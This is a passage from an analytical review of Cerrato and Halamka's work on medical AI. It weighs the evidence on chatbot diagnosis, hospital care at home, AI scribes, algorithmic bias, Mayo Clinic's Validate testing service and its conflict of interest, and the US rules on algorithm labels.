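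Halamka was bolder about summaries. At a Mayo lecture he had loaded a 3,000-page patient record into Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, and invited the audience to ask it questions. The imaginary patient had arrived at three on a Sunday morning, after 75 hospital stays, saying only that she felt weak. The model answered every question about her drugs and operations within seconds. Halamka admitted that it wasn't perfect but wanted only "a couple of quarters" to improve it. The demonstration showed the model's speed well, but he didn't say how many of the answers were wrong, and a doctor at that hour has no time to check them against 3,000 pages.

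Since then, language models have become very good at diagnosing written cases. Topol describes six experiments, published in *Science* in 2026, that compared two OpenAI models with doctors. In a simulation based on emergency room decisions, the model o1 did better than two doctors at the first assessment. In an earlier study, in which actors played patients in 150 scenarios, AI beat specialists on 30 of 32 measures.

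Studies in working clinics are fewer, but some are encouraging. In a randomized trial covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians made fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment when they had an AI adviser. In an eye care trial, doctors using AI reached the right diagnosis in 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% for doctors without it. Neither trial tested AI alone, but a small study of 100 real patients compared a model directly with primary care doctors and found them about equally good at diagnosis and planning treatment.

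Patients using chatbots by themselves have done worse. Topol cites a randomized trial in which people worked through ten medical scenarios with a language model's help and did poorly. When other researchers tested ChatGPT Health with simulated patients, it failed to recommend hospital care for some emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. People describe their symptoms less fully to an AI than to a doctor, which may partly explain the poor results. In a written case, a doctor has already picked out the relevant facts.

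Topol concludes that there is very little evidence that language models improve patients' health. He concedes that models are out of date by the time journals publish the tests. OpenAI had replaced o1 several times before its test results were published, so the results on written cases probably understate what current models can do. The results are less informative about how doctors will use the models. In several studies, AI alone did better than doctors using AI, which suggests that some doctors overrule good advice.

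Doctors haven't waited for an answer before using generative AI. In the American Medical Association's March 2026 survey of 1,700 doctors, 72% used it for some purpose and 35% used it in direct patient care. Mayo hasn't waited either and has a new chatbot for clinicians. Halamka's caution was reasonable in 2023, but the models have since improved enough to make it outdated. By August 2025, he and Cerrato had become worried about the users. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, a column listed by Mediformatica, they asked whether chatbots were making clinicians lazy or too trusting.

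### Hospital treatment at home

Topol asked whether hospitals might one day keep only their emergency departments, operating rooms and intensive care units, and treat everybody else at home. Halamka replied that Mayo and its partners had already treated about 23,000 patients at home. He thought home treatment would suit about 30% of the people who come to an emergency department with an acute illness. He judges who is suitable by how fast they could get worse. Patients with heart failure, pneumonia or chronic lung disease usually deteriorate over hours, which leaves time to react, but someone with a dangerous heart rhythm can deteriorate in minutes and should stay in hospital.

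Halamka said that outcomes, safety and quality were the same for care at home as in hospital, and that patients liked it better. They sleep in their own beds, eat their own food and are less exposed to hospital infections. He said it should be the standard of care for about 30% of patients. Topol asked whether that meant nobody needed to run randomized trials. Halamka answered that there had been enough studies and that the data were "very compelling".

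The results from the 23,000 patients are weaker evidence than they sound, because doctors chose these patients for being stable. Suppose that 4% of all hospital patients die, but that only 2% of patients as stable as these would die in hospital. If 4% of those treated at home died, the outcomes would be "the same" as for hospital patients overall, even though care at home had doubled the death rate. Halamka didn't say which groups he was comparing. The high satisfaction scores have a similar weakness, since people who dislike the idea of being treated at home can refuse it.

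Halamka could have cited better evidence from the randomized trials of hospital care at home that researchers have run since the 1990s. On the whole, carefully chosen patients in these trials have done about as well at home as in hospital. Many of the trials were small, and they can't show that 30% is the right share. That figure depends on the home as well as the illness, since a patient with pneumonia may live alone or two hours from the nearest nurse.

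The US Medicare agency had the same problem comparing patients when it evaluated its home hospital programme in 2024. It found that patients treated at home generally had lower death rates than similar patients in hospital, but they were also less likely to be poor and more likely to live in cities. The agency adjusted for differences it could measure, though its records contain little about whether patients have enough space at home or family nearby.

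How far the idea spreads will depend on money. Medicare began paying hospitals for this kind of care in 2020 under an emergency pandemic rule, which Congress has since extended several times. Halamka told CXOTalk that hospital chiefs worry about losing money and about staff who are burned out or hard to recruit, and that they don't wake up wanting an algorithm. He presented care at home as a new source of income. That may be the quickest way to persuade a hospital, but the income also gives the hospital a reason to broaden its definition of a suitable patient.

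### Empathy, spirituality and time

The "high-touch" half of the argument is based on the idea, stated in Horvitz's foreword, that technology can't replace human sympathy. In *At the Intersection of Technology and Spirituality*, Halamka and Cerrato call the pursuit of digital tools "hollow" if it ignores the values behind good care. They want clinicians to attend to patients' spiritual needs, and they complain that many doctors leave matters of fear and death to the clergy. They cite a study in which patients with greater spiritual needs were less satisfied with their care.

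That study doesn't show that spiritual care would make patients more satisfied. People who are dying or in pain are likely to have both more spiritual needs and more to complain about, so the severity of their illness could explain the link. Halamka and Cerrato define spirituality very broadly. Their list of its signs includes patience, humility, kindness and self-discipline, and an atheist doctor could have nearly all of them. This broad definition makes their advice easy to accept but leaves open the harder question of whether a doctor should discuss faith with a patient or call a chaplain.

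Halamka told Kula (2024), in *Platform Powers Answers*, that any doctor whom AI can replace should be replaced. Some recent findings challenge the idea that empathy makes doctors irreplaceable. Topol cites a review of 15 studies that compared patients' text conversations with chatbots and with clinicians. In 13 of them, patients found the chatbots more empathetic. Chatbots have unlimited time to write a kind message, unlike a doctor answering dozens of messages after work. The studies didn't test doctors sitting with patients at the bedside, which is the kind of contact Cerrato and Halamka want to protect.

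Such contact takes time, and AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, are the technology most likely to free some. Halamka said he had proposed something like this ten years earlier, when people told him it would never happen. He tried a scribe while talking to his mother about her brain abscess. She mentioned that she lived alone and that her husband had died 13 years earlier, and the software described her as an 81-year-old widow, although neither of them had used the word "widow". The inference was correct, and Halamka was impressed. But a scribe that makes inferences will sometimes make wrong ones, so the doctor has to spend some of the saved time checking for errors.

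Topol writes that AI scribes save clinicians time and reduce burnout. The first randomized trials, published in 2025, found modest time savings that varied by product. Even a few minutes a day could matter to a patient if the doctor spent them listening. Topol fears that administrators will fill the time with more appointments, and he wants doctors to band together and refuse. Halamka's pitch to hospitals is that AI could get every doctor and nurse "home for dinner". That is a humane use of the time, but it doesn't give patients any more of it, and a hospital that is losing money will be tempted to book more appointments instead.

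## Patient data, biased algorithms and trust

Developers need patient records to build tools like these, and hospitals need a reason to trust the results. The safeguards that Horvitz mentions in his foreword come from a journal article that Cerrato and Halamka published a year before the book with Michael Pencina, a vice dean for data science at Duke University. The publisher lists the article as supporting content. *A proposal for developing a platform that evaluates algorithmic equity and accuracy* (Cerrato, Halamka and Pencina, 2022) argues that enthusiasm for medical AI exceeds the evidence that it is accurate and fair.

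### How the platform handles patient records

Mayo Clinic Platform lets outside companies work on patient records without taking copies away. Its 2023 white paper, *Data Behind Glass*, describes a network of organisations that each keep their records on their own systems. Before a customer sees any records, experts remove or disguise the identifying details. For example, they can shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so that a researcher can still see that a stroke came nine days after an operation, but not when either happened.

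The customer logs in to a secure workspace to train a model. Mayo checks any code the customer brings in, forbids moving data in or out, and releases only summary results that meet its threshold for aggregation. To test a finished model, the network usually runs it against the records through an encrypted exchange that hides the records from the developer and the model from the hospital.

This is much safer than selling copies of the records, which nobody can get back, but some risk to privacy remains. Customers may look at individual de-identified records while they build a model, and Mayo relies on rules as well as technical barriers to stop them identifying the patients. Someone who knows that a neighbour had a rare tumour at 34, then twins, then a broken hip may be able to recognise the neighbour's record without a name. Doctors' notes are especially hard to de-identify, because a doctor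 may have mentioned a patient's job or a relative's accident. Mayo Clinic's *By eliminating bias in AI models and offering access to deidentified data* counts 644 million notes from 5.3 million patients.

De-identifying a copy of patient data also does not protect the original. For the project described in their paper, Mayo and Duke analysed de-identified data on about 125 million people from Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims. In 2024 hackers broke into Change Healthcare's systems and stole identifiable information on roughly 190 million people.

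Patients have little say in how their data is shared. American privacy law doesn't require hospitals to ask permission before sharing properly de-identified records. The white paper calls patients the Platform's "most important partners", but hospitals and companies agree on the terms.

Another drawback of keeping the data in place is that an outside researcher who doubts a result can't take the records away and repeat the analysis, and needs the Platform's permission to work on them at all. This matters because the Platform also sells assessments of whether algorithms work.

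### The evidence of bias and weak testing

The most important example in the 2022 paper is a commercial risk score that health systems used to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer examined the scores of 43,539 white and 6,059 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

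The score's developers designed it to predict the cost of a patient's care in a year, and used that cost as a stand-in for illness. But sick people who can't get to a clinic have very low costs. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that Black patients had lower costs because discrimination by providers and distrust of the health system reduced their access to care. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites Obermeyer's estimate that correcting the score would have raised the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

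A larger or more diverse database would not have solved this problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. The score could have predicted costs equally well for both groups and still been unfair. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the error, since the tester would compare the predictions with the same misleading costs.

More diverse data does help with other kinds of bias. Cerrato and colleagues cite a study of software that diagnoses 14 chest diseases from X-rays. The software did worse on patients of one sex when only a quarter of its training images came from that sex than when half did. An algorithm that isn't biased against anyone can also fail in a new place. When researchers modelled the risk of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, at two hospitals, the ten strongest risk factors at one were quite different from those at the other.

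Hospitals might expect the FDA to catch such problems. Cerrato and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 AI devices that the agency had approved:

- 126 relied solely on retrospective studies, which test an algorithm on old records
- 93 did not report an evaluation at more than one site
- 59 did not give the number of patients in the test
- 17 discussed how the device performed in a demographic subgroup

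None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which, like Mayo's electrocardiogram trial, follows new patients as they come in. Some companies may have run tests that they didn't report, but hospitals can't use those results.

The analysis is now old, and the FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues. But strong evidence is still scarce. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared devices.

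### Three remedies

Halamka was already calling for a "nutrition label" on algorithms at a conference in 2021, as Health Populi reported. He asked his audience to imagine an algorithm for reading electrocardiograms, built from the records of a million "Scandinavian Lutherans". He said nobody could tell whether it would work in Spain, because developers didn't publish the statistics that would help to determine this.

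The first of three remedies in the 2022 paper is a label that would list the "ingredients" of an algorithm, including where the training data came from, who the patients were, how the developers tested the model and whether anyone had studied it in routine care. The paper includes a sample label for an invented product, RadiologyIntel, which helps radiologists read abdominal scans. In the example, its makers trained it on 55,000 patients at an academic hospital and tested it on 35,000 at a community hospital. The label lists the patients' ethnic mix (60% white, 18% Hispanic, 13% Black, 6% Asian and 3% other) and includes a warning for hospitals to stop using the product if its performance or their patients change significantly.

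The sample label also looks thorough but leaves out what a buyer most needs. It gives the share of Black patients in the data but not how well the product works for them. Under "bias assessment" it names two software tools but no findings, and the lines for sensitivity and specificity are blank. The authors call it a simplified starting point. A better version could easily include these results, but only after someone had produced them.

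Cerrato and Halamka's second remedy is a service that would compare commercial algorithms, much as the American magazine *Consumer Reports* tests cars and appliances. This would help a hospital more than a label would, because a hospital choosing between two products needs to know how both perform on the same patients. It would also be much harder to provide, since the testers would need patient records as well as the developers' cooperation. The third remedy combines the other two.

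Whichever remedy hospitals adopt, Cerrato and colleagues want several laboratories to test products and several separate bodies to certify them using the results. This division is sensible because a developer unhappy with one laboratory could go to another, and no single organisation would control both testing and certification.

However, a single test would not be enough. Cerrato and colleagues say that one hospital algorithm had to be switched off during the pandemic because the patients had changed and it was raising false alarms. They identify it as the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the records company Epic, but the letter they cite concerned a different Epic product, a sepsis alert. The example still supports regular retesting, which their sample label mentions only as a warning to the user.

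### What Validate reports

Mayo's own testing service, Validate, tests developers' algorithms on de-identified records from more than 10 million patients. MedTech Dive reported that the analysis can take two to three weeks and that developers may publicise their scores.

*Addressing racial disparities in surgical care with machine learning* (Halamka, Bydon and colleagues, 2022) describes the results that Validate gives an algorithm's developer. Validate calculates the algorithm's sensitivity and specificity, the share of flagged patients who are sick, and the share of cleared patients who are healthy. It also reports the area under the curve, the probability that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It can break down performance by race, age, sex, obesity, income and other characteristics.

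The breakdown matters because a good overall result can hide a bad one. Suppose an algorithm looks for cancer in two groups of patients, with these invented results:

| | Cancers present | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 900 | 830 | 92% |
| Second group | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A hospital that saw only the 90% figure would not know that the algorithm misses three in ten cancers in the second group. If most of its own patients were in that group, it would also get far worse results than the developer advertised.

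Validate's report is only as reliable as the outcome it checks predictions against. If a developer submitted the cost-based risk score and Validate compared its predictions with actual costs, the score might pass the check for both Black and white patients. Halamka, Bydon and their co-authors quote a Johns Hopkins University checklist that would catch the mistake, because it requires a person to judge whether the predicted outcome is a fair stand-in for patients' health or needs.

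The phrase "eliminating bias" in the headline of Mayo's announcement of Validate is too strong. Validate measures differences between groups, but the developer still has to correct them.

Cerrato and colleagues warn that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal benefit either. Suppose the algorithm found 90 of every 100 cancers in both groups, but 80 of those 90 patients in the first group got prompt surgery and only 45 in the second. The second group would benefit much less, even though the algorithm was equally accurate for both. Cerrato and colleagues point out that a hospital can often fix such a gap by changing what it does with the results. Here it might pay for transport or reserve operating slots. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* adds that a model that works equally well for everyone can still widen inequality if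 only rich academic hospitals have it.

### Mayo's conflict of interest

The main objection is that Cerrato and Halamka's employer, Mayo, stands to gain from all this. Mayo builds algorithms, sells developers the data to build their own, and charges for validation. Its staff also helped to found the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals, technology companies and others that writes standards for the industry. Halamka, Bydon and their co-authors, all from Mayo, wrote in 2022 that "several of us" had assembled the coalition.

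The 2022 paper declares no competing interests, although its first page lists Cerrato's and Halamka's posts at Mayo Clinic Platform and the text mentions Mayo's financial interest in a bowel cancer test used in the research. It also recommends a shared "data and algorithm platform" for testing models, but does not mention that two of its three authors worked for a business building one.

Cerrato and Halamka submitted the paper in May 2021, when Validate may not have been ready to sell. By August 2022, four months after publication, it was on offer. In *Changing the Future of Health Care with the Right AI Validating Tools*, they cited the paper's findings on bias and presented Validate as the response. They predicted that Validate and the Coalition's work together would be "a game changer". The paper's evidence of bias comes from other researchers and is sound regardless of who cites it. But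 their interest in Validate is relevant to the solution they propose, and they should have declared it.

In its announcement, Mayo goes further and tells clinicians that they can trust Validate as "an independent third-party source". This is doubtful, because a start-up can train its algorithm on Mayo's data, have Mayo validate it, and then use another Mayo product to install it in hospitals.

 

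*How Do You Construct a Safe, Effective Algorithm?*, by Halamka, Cerrato and Makhni, describes that last product, called Deploy, and Mayo's process for judging whether an algorithm is ready for use. Mayo therefore has a commercial reason to want algorithms to pass. The training and test records may also come from the same hospitals, which would make the test easier to pass. If developers can publicise good scores and withhold bad ones, hospitals will see a flattering selection.

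The best reply is that somebody has to do the testing, and few organisations can. In the invented cancer example, the second group had 100 cancers, enough to place the true sensitivity between about 60% and 79%. If the group had ten cancers and the algorithm found seven, the true sensitivity could be from about 35% to 93%. If one person in 1,000 has the cancer and the second group makes up a tenth of all patients, a tester needs a million patients' records to find 100 cases in that group. Most organisations with that many detailed records are large hospital systems or companies with their own products.

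This is a good reason for Mayo to run tests, but it doesn't make Mayo independent. Mayo could answer much of the objection by publishing every result, including the failures, and by sending its own algorithms to a rival's laboratory. The 2022 paper's plan for several laboratories and separate certifiers would also help, as long as the same few institutions didn't run them all.

### Labels and laboratories by 2026

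The US government adopted something close to Cerrato and Halamka's label and is now abandoning it. Under a rule finalised in late 2023, companies that sell certified health record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with it, starting in January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

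In October 2026 the federal office that certifies the software issued a new rule, HTI-5, that removes the label requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. The office had first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and in the end dropped 14, but it removed the label requirement as proposed.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The first point is fair, since Cerrato and colleagues expected that some clinicians would need training to compare labels. But most commenters opposed the proposal, and some replied that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. The third point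 is weak because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the same facts from developers, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Developers have a poor record of volunteering them. Halamka, Bydon and their co-authors cite a study from before the federal rule that compared the documentation of 12 Epic models with 15 reporting guidelines. The median completion rate was 39%.

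The Coalition for Health AI offers a voluntary alternative. Its own "model card", which Halamka, Cerrato and Makhni compare to a food label, is meant to standardise what testing laboratories report. In late 2023, Halamka, Pencina, two federal officials and others proposed a national network of such laboratories in the medical journal *JAMA*.

In 2024 Republican members of Congress warned that the laboratories could create a conflict of interest, because large companies and hospitals in the Coalition could be judging their smaller competitors' products. Health officials in the Trump administration were also hostile to the Coalition and said in 2025 that it did not speak for them. No federal rule requires developers to send their algorithms to an outside laboratory.

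The Coalition has carried on without federal backing. In July 2026 it began a programme to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according to *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). Some states have opened "sandboxes", in which companies can try out medical AI under supervision. The Coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, thinks these could supply missing evidence. He said the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work, according to *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026).

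For now, most of the checking falls to hospitals. In a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have run these tests. Hospitals with less money have the most to gain from an outside laboratory and are the least able to make a software company disclose its test results.
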